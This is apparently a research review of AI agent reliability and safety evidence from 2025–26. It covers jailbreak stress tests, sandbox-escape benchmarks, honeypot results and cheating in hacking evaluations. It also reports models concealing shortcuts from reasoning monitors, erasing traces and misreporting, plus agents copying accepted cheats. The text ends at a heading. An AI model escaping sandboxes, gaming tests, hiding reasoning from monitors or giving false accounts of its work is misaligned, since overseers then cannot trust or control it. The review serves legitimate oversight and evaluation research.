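Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from those two numbers, because it started much closer to its ceiling. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 for robustness, so there was little left to gain. It is fairer to compare how much of each shortfall has been removed. Accuracy was 83 points short of perfect and is now 20 short, so about three quarters of its shortfall is gone. Reliability was 31 points short and is now 15 short, so about half of its shortfall is gone.

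About four fifths of the improvement came from predictability, which rose by 0.38 between the two models, while consistency and robustness each rose by 0.05. This is less encouraging because the study's overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always claimed complete confidence would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more predictable as it got more answers right, even if it became no better at judging when it was likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

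Outcome consistency also rises with accuracy once an agent succeeds more often than it fails. On GAIA it rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the lowest score possible at each model's accuracy also rose, from almost 0 to 0.27. We can correct for this by measuring how far each model got from its minimum towards a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 73% of that distance and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 77%. The gains in the other three Google comparisons were 3 to 6 percentage points. These improvements are small and come from small samples, but all four comparisons showed one.

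The reliability of Google's models is therefore rising slowly. On τ-bench, Princeton University found that accuracy rose from 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. On GAIA, however, the group found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it said the model handles long tasks "with rigor and consistency" and finds ways to check its own work. The company was mainly describing software engineering, so its description and the GAIA result could both be true.

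An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the reliability problem might solve itself as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit but consider it nearly irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. The second reason is weaker, because a customer's job doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new test. On a job where accuracy reaches 95%, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.81, and at 99% it can't be lower than 0.96. Greater capability does eventually make agents consistent on tasks they have mastered, but they remain unreliable on tasks they have only partly mastered, and people keep giving them new tasks of this kind.

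Some models were more consistent on the hardest of GAIA's three difficulty levels, probably because they failed more consistently there. As difficulty rose, costs became less predictable for most models, and confidence ratings became slightly less informative. Robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty.

These results don't isolate the effect of capability, because developers change a model's training as well as its size. The researchers suspect that developers deliberately worked on calibration and safety, the two properties that improved most. If so, reliability improves when developers work on it, which fits the view that it needs its own engineering. The study also didn't vary containment, so it offers no evidence that weak containment causes the inconsistency.

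### How far two benchmarks generalise

GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The group says this is because τ-bench is a closed, structured environment with a limited set of actions, while agents on GAIA use the open web. If that is right, agents will be more dependable in narrow jobs than in open-ended ones, but two benchmarks are too few to establish this as a general rule. τ-bench also has so few tasks that a single one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

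Evidence from other tasks is somewhat more favourable. In the METR data discussed earlier, every run ended the same way in 83% of sets. Each of those sets would score 1 for outcome consistency, so the average would be at least 0.83, close to the best results in the Princeton study. The average may be this high simply because more of METR's tasks are very easy or very hard for the agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns about this kind of problem, since the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the judge.

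The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, matters too. The group used one scaffold per benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Princeton University recorded 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with one scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. After correcting some grading errors, the group declared that benchmark solved, according to *HAL*, its wider leaderboard for agents. Those figures are for accuracy, but a scaffold that can nearly double accuracy could plausibly change reliability as well.

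Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, may also affect the comparison between older and newer models. The group set it to zero where it could, which removes most of the randomness. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which don't offer that control and ran on their providers' defaults, so some of their inconsistency may come from this difference. The group also warns that users who raise the temperature to get better results may see less consistency than the study found.

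When the Princeton researchers audited their own scaffold on GAIA, they found that agents could find the correct answers in a file available to them and on websites that host the benchmark. In many cases, agents went straight to such a site. The researchers closed these routes for the final version, so the current scores are more believable than the earlier ones, but the problem shows how easily a benchmark can overstate what agents can do.

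The newest models in the study are also no longer the most capable. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model 157 points on Epoch's index of general capability, where the best score is now 173. Opus 4.7 ranked third when Anthropic released it in April 2026 and now ranks thirtieth. The dashboard stops in May, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

### Whether retries and checks close the gap

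Inconsistency is sometimes easy to fix by retrying. If the two agents that are each 80% accurate can try again whenever a perfect checker detects a failure, the agent that succeeds 8 times in 10 on every task will succeed within three attempts 99.2% of the time, assuming its attempts are independent. The agent that always fails the same 20% of tasks will still fail them. With a good checker, the agent with the lower consistency score is therefore better.

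Real checkers make mistakes. If a checker approves 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, about 95% of the results it approves from the first agent will be correct. That is better than 80%, but about one in 20 approved results is still wrong. An agent's own confidence is a much worse check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so.

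Another approach is to run the agent five times and take the most common answer. With a success rate of 80% on each run, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. This works for a question with one short answer, as on GAIA, but not for a refund, because the agent can't issue it five times and keep the most common result.

Unreliability therefore matters less when someone can recognise a failure and undo it. Programmers can often do both, since they can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails. Rabanser and colleagues think human review is why coding assistants spread so widely despite being unreliable. They argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Containment can make retrying safe for more tasks, because an agent can fail repeatedly in a sandbox and pass on only a result that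 has passed checks.

But the more a developer relies on an automatic check, the more it matters that the agent doesn't cheat. Retrying until something passes would select for incorrect work that passes a faulty test, like the work of the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments.

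## Stress tests of safeguards and isolation

The Princeton study left out deliberate attacks, which are a harder test than ordinary variation and accidents. If greater capability alone protected models, attackers would have to work harder against each more capable model, even if its developer had not improved the safeguards.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. For its chapter on safeguards, AISI's researchers posed as attackers and looked for jailbreaks, attacks that make a model give answers its developer's policies forbid. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a reusable recipe and contrasted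 it with a trick that gets one toxic remark out of a chatbot.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers AISI obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Since experts eventually jailbroke every system, the useful comparison is how long each one took.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer system took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. In the same report, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but safeguards against biological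 misuse don't seem to have been falling behind capabilities.

However, a comparison of two systems can't establish a trend. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the change as one "between model generations". AISI didn't name the systems or say whether one company made both, so part of the change may come from a difference between developers. On the other hand, AISI's experts had probably become better attackers by the second test, in which case the improvement was greater than 40-fold.

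Davies called hours of effort a "pretty rough metric". The industry has only recently begun to agree on other measures. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Explained* reported that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released its first common framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards.

Seven hours is still less than a day's work for one expert, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

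### How protection varies

Protection also varied about tenfold between recent systems from different companies, and about thirtyfold between types of request to the same system. The table gives approximate figures from AISI's report and Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
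| Recent systems from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One system, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The last row is the most informative because it compares requests to the same model, which holds capability constant. One kind of request took about 30 times as long to unlock as the other. Davies attributes this to companies' work specifically on biological misuse. The International AI Safety Report explains this focus. Several companies could not rule out through testing that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with stronger safeguards in 2025.

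Effort may not explain the whole difference. AISI points out that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a filter can block more without hindering ordinary customers. Security engineers make many of the same requests as hackers, so equally strong protection against cyberattacks would probably mean refusing more legitimate work.

Many models lack basic protection. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only 40% of the models compared refused more than 80% of harmful biology prompts, and 35% refused fewer than half.

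Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. A user can easily remove the refusals a developer trained into the model and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

### Does capability predict robustness?

AISI also plotted the capability of a set of models against their robustness to attack. The attacks came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI's sponsorship in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some not in the competition. Most of the agents built on these models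 broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

AISI measured capability by scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and robustness by the average success rate of the selected attacks. It reported an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness in this sample.

The correlation is the square root of R², about 0.31, and it is positive, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. Davies acknowledged this trend but considered it small next to the 40-fold change. The competition paper calls the correlation "non-negligible" but gives examples that don't fit it. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not proportionally harder to attack. Giving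 models more computing power to reason with had no consistent effect on robustness.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about models in general. If the plot has one point for each of the 19 models, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. At the top of that range, capability would account for almost half of the variation. GPQA is also a questionable measure of capability, and Davies called it "flawed". Knowing chemistry needn't help an agent recognize a deceptive email, and a test of that skill might predict robustness better.

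Any correlation between capability and safeguard strength may reflect spending rather than capability, because companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them. Comparing models from different companies can't separate the two effects.

Later competitions have produced similar results with newer models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Gray Swan reported 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through instructions hidden in material they read. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was again only weakly correlated with robustness.

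Google has since moved from last place to first. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety on 1 December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result against hidden instructions. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Leading closed models did well and open-weight models generally did worse, so a new plot might show a closer relationship than the one from 2025. But Gemini 4 is more capable than Gemini 2.5 and also had more recent safety work, so it's unclear which of the two was responsible for Google's improvement.

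### Protection as a choice

AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. It gave no figures for what each company spent, so this is the judgement of people who have worked closely with the developers. Safeguards within a single model differ in strength between kinds of request, which supports the conclusion.

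If AISI is right, more capable models are not automatically better protected, but protection need not fall behind as capability grows, because a company that works on its safeguards can make them much stronger within months. The mismatch between capability and protection would then be a choice developers make, at least where methods to reduce it exist.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested this more directly by running the same attacks on four companies' flagship models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of mostly public techniques and had experts assemble another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and hacking.

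| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology." It attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and says every weakness the tests exposed belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

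The two models that withstood the attacks were probably also the more capable pair, so the ranking alone doesn't rule out capability as the cause. A comparison of two versions of Grok is more informative. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found at least as many in the newer model. A general gain in capability should have helped in all five areas, so the improvement in only one suggests that somebody worked on that area specifically.

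Investment in safeguards makes a model harder to attack but doesn't make it secure. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though such attacks can be more powerful. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model had held up in FAR.AI's tests.

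Davies said each time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A developer therefore has to keep investing just to maintain the same level of protection. A more capable model can even weaken an existing safeguard. In AISI's example, a separate monitoring model is too weak to understand everything the main model and an attacker can say to each other. The developer then has to improve the monitor along with the model, which is close to the original claim that containment must match capability.

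One company's choice also protects only its own models. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model can try another. According to AISI, by July 2026 leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI describing such open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Strong safeguards on the leading closed models give defenders time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer", and in hacking it is getting shorter.

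With present methods, effort may not be enough to safeguard open-weight models. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models worked well as a safeguard, but that users might undo it by training the models further.

The government said the *Frontier AI Trends Report* would become a regular publication, but AISI had not listed a second edition by late November 2026, so there is no updated figure to show whether the time needed for a jailbreak has kept rising.

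### From outside attackers to the system itself

All of these tests involve a person trying to make a model misbehave, so they provide little evidence about what an agent does when nobody is attacking it. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Detecting that kind of behaviour depends on monitoring the agent, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

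Isolation is meant to limit the damage when monitoring fails. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that more capable models generally escaped more often on AISI's sandbox escape benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview, released within two months of the benchmark, saturated the public version.

The researchers had put known weaknesses into those sandboxes and used little monitoring, so the result doesn't show that models can escape from a well-maintained one. It also can't settle whether capable models will find new flaws, as the search argument predicts. Marchand and colleagues recommend configuring sandboxes carefully, fixing flaws quickly and adding stronger layers of isolation, all of which developers can already do.

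As with jailbreaks, much of the protection depends on whether developers apply known methods. But a sandbox with an unrepaired flaw may contain one model and fail to contain its more capable successor.

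## Tests of honesty and rule-keeping, and whether the tests can be believed

An agent that could break out of a flawed sandbox does no harm if it never tries. So developers also test whether their models follow rules when breaking them would be advantageous. Many of these tests are honeypots, controlled scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. A good result can mean that the model is well behaved or that it detected the test, and these explanations have become harder to tell apart.

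### Temptation in a weakened sandbox

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so a model that obeyed the rules had to accept failing those. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

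| Model | Scenarios in which it used out-of-bounds credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 went out of bounds about a seventh as often as Mythos 5.1, and not because it was less able. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that its chance of succeeding at a given task is almost double that of Mythos 5.1. A more capable model can therefore behave better, at least on this test.

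Something other than capability probably explains most of the fall in the rate since Mythos 5, and safety training is the obvious candidate. Mythos 5.2 is substantially more capable than Opus 5.5, but their rates differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, which is well within chance.

After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic replayed the run from a point in the transcript. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

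The 3.1% rate applies to heavy temptation, not to ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish its task without breaking a rule. The rate still isn't negligible, because an agent that faced 50 such temptations, with an independent 3.1% chance of breaking a rule each time, would have about a 79% chance of doing so at least once.

Rule-keeping can also improve while honesty gets worse. Mythos 5.1 went out of bounds about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, called for it. A single score for "alignment" could hide a change like this.

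### Cheating in AISI's hacking tests

Anthropic was testing its own models. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute looked at models from several developers and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat.

In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. It has to hack to find the flag, but only within a stated scope. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside that scope or did something the rules prohibited to take a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI applied the label whether or not a model seemed to intend deception.

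To check large numbers of runs, AISI used another language model as a monitor. It read all the reasoning and actions in each run and marked whether the tested model had cheated and which actions were involved. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by comparing its output with cases people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums.

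Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. The rate of attempts differed between models but showed no clear trend with capability. AISI says this is because the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. That fits the near-tie between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

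However, a flat rate of detected cheating could hide a rising rate of actual cheating if more capable models are better at evading the monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of runs for both an old model and a new one. If it catches 90% of the old model's cheating and 60% of the new one's, the true cheating rates are about 11% and 17%. AISI expects detection to get harder as models improve, though it hasn't shown that this happened in its data.

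Each attempt can also become more damaging while the rate of attempts stays the same. AISI accidentally misconfigured one task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. Containment made up for the failure of alignment, and the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

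AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding, since models often described actions as allowed when AISI counted them as cheating. Either way, a model's own account can't establish that it followed the rules.

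Cheating can also distort measurements of capability, as the leaked answers on GAIA could. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no published score inflated by cheating they missed. The review takes time and doesn't always make the result reliable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents that behave well alone

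Most tests of rule-keeping put one model in one environment, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that read and build on each other's work. Vaid's 17 experiments on cheating, with about 20,000 agents, show that testing agents alone can be misleading about how they behave in teams. Among agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

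The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings, but the text in front of the agent differed. A test of a single agent never shows it a teammate's accepted cheat, so a developer could run that test thousands of times and measure the 7% very precisely without learning what a team would do.

In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A test of one agent could have caught this problem, but only if it had included the sentence.

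Agents may copy a cheat because an "accepted" label works as permission, or because the cheat shows them code that passes when honest code can't. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the cheat the same and changing only the label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted", so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated, which suggests that seeing the method also matters.

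This limits what monitoring can achieve. A monitor that catches a violation but leaves it where other agents can read it may help spread it. Even a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate only reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

In the networks of 256 agents, agents cheated far more often next to a cheating neighbour (44% against 2%), and one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Warnings worked best before the system had approved a cheat. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when a teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

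A Google DeepMind study of 100 agents found similar behaviour but didn't compare conditions in this way. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately when one agent's exploit spread through their shared library. The exploit helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

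Agents that copy a cheat may have been inclined to cheat anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about the Hugging Face breach, where agents were unlikely to find the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The same doubt applies to some of Vaid's figures, including the 94%, which comes from teams whose records filled up with their members' own work. But Vaid also planted records, so the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat, and prior inclination can't explain the large differences that resulted. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it contained one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%.

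It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond these experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating also did not always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

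Not all models copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it had also done well in Anthropic's sandbox. Vaid cites another group's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this doesn't seem to be a consistent difference between the two companies' models.

### When a model suspects a test

The model with the lowest rate in Anthropic's sandbox also said unusually often that it suspected it was being evaluated. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, did this more than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

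Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a careful reasoner might well consider it often. But when suspicion is this common, there are very few cases in which to observe the model without it.

When a model almost always suspects it is being tested, a low average rate of rule-breaking can reveal little about how it behaves when it doesn't. For example, a model might suspect a test in 96% of scenarios and break the rules in 3.1% of all scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, it also breaks the rules in 3.1% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. If it never breaks a rule while suspicious, all its violations fall in the remaining 4% of scenarios, and its rate there is about 78%. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 3.1% come from different tests, so the calculation doesn't estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it is unsuspecting.

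Evaluation awareness also appears outside Anthropic's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's documents on that model, reports much higher evaluation awareness than before and finds mixed evidence on whether it matters.

### Does suspicion change conduct?

A model can notice that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. If it does, the 96% figure doesn't undermine the good scores. Whether noticing a test changes behavior has to be measured, and the answer seems to vary between models.

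In *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, Tangermann quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Gemini 4 Argon decided against tampering with a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason has much less force when researchers aren't watching.

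*Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* reports that Anthropic suggested a more charitable explanation, in which a model that notices a test might simply be reminded of its ethical principles and have no wish to deceive the testers. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but if the reminder improves its behavior, the test will still overestimate how well the model behaves without one.

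Mythos 5 shows that a model doesn't always behave better when it suspects its setting is artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI reconstructed the July evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It seems to have used the belief that the setting was artificial mostly as an excuse.

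Other training can make a model behave worse when it expects to be judged. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many flawed in ways that rewarded cheating. In ordinary conversation, this "Hacker Opus" still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An obvious test would make such a model look more dangerous than it is in casual conversation, though many real tasks also come with an automatic check that resembles a grader.

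Suspecting a test therefore need not change how a model behaves, but nobody can assume this of a particular model without checking. Until someone has checked, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. A violation shows that the model will break the rule in at least some circumstances, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model thought the setting was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspected a test, because the model might behave worse without that suspicion.

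One useful check would be to run the same scenario in versions that a model does and doesn't recognise as a test. Another would be to measure how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. If that rate were also close to 96%, behaviour in tests ought to carry over to ordinary work, because the model would be treating almost everything as a possible test. But in 2025 Anthropic thought that refusals based on suspicion of a test or trick were "likely to be rare in deployment".

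### Shortcuts that leave no trace in the reasoning

Researchers learn much of what they know about models' suspicion and cheating from their chains of thought, which works only if the models write down the relevant reasoning. In AISI's hacking tests, models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. Other models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

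Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on how the model changed during training. The model mostly learned to write less about its shortcuts. Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

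If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious language would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of them. It was a small run, though, and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor, though much less complete. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise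 what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

A penalty on actions alone can only punish violations that someone detects. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Such training will favour breaking the rule whenever that yields more reward on average, even after penalties.

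Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task, and that it finishes 20% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it doesn't. If the monitor catches 30% of violations and the agent loses 1 point each time it is caught, obedience earns 0.2 points on average and disobedience earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The penalty would have to exceed about 2.3 points for obedience to score higher. If the agent then learned to hide its violations and the monitor caught only 10% of them, the penalty would have to exceed 7 points.

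Baum argues that adding alignment training may not solve this. An agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. It would then do well on tests that resemble alignment training and go back to breaking rules on tasks that don't.

This argument about incentives doesn't establish that any released model has learned to behave this way. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox is some evidence against it, because those tasks gave a strong incentive to cheat. But a model that had learned to recognise alignment tests could also have produced that fall, and Mythos 5.2 very often considers whether it is being tested.

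### Evidence a model can't influence so easily

Researchers can also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, which it doesn't compose for readers. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. A tool that translates internal activity into words labelled the removal "cleanup to avoid detection".

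In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It then reported a range narrow enough to look accurate but wide enough not to look suspicious, and the tool's translation included the phrase "maintaining plausible deniability". Anthropic said such behaviour was extremely rare. It was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. Both cases show that a model's written explanation can be false while there is still other evidence of what it is doing.

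It is uncertain how long such evidence will stay available. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate.

When Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, it relied on honeypots, monitoring during training, external testing, studies of the model's internal activity and reviews of transcripts from inside the company. Transcripts of real work are particularly valuable because they contain no staged scenario for the model to recognise. But a reviewer still has to notice what went wrong, and violations are hardest to notice when the model neither mentions them in its reasoning nor admits to them afterwards.

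## Investigations of the 2026 test-environment breaches

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems or people while being tested for hacking ability. Because the targets were real, these cases are a useful check on staged tests, although some of the agents believed they were in a simulation. The OpenAI case is the most serious and by far the best documented.

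### From a note in May to a break-in in July

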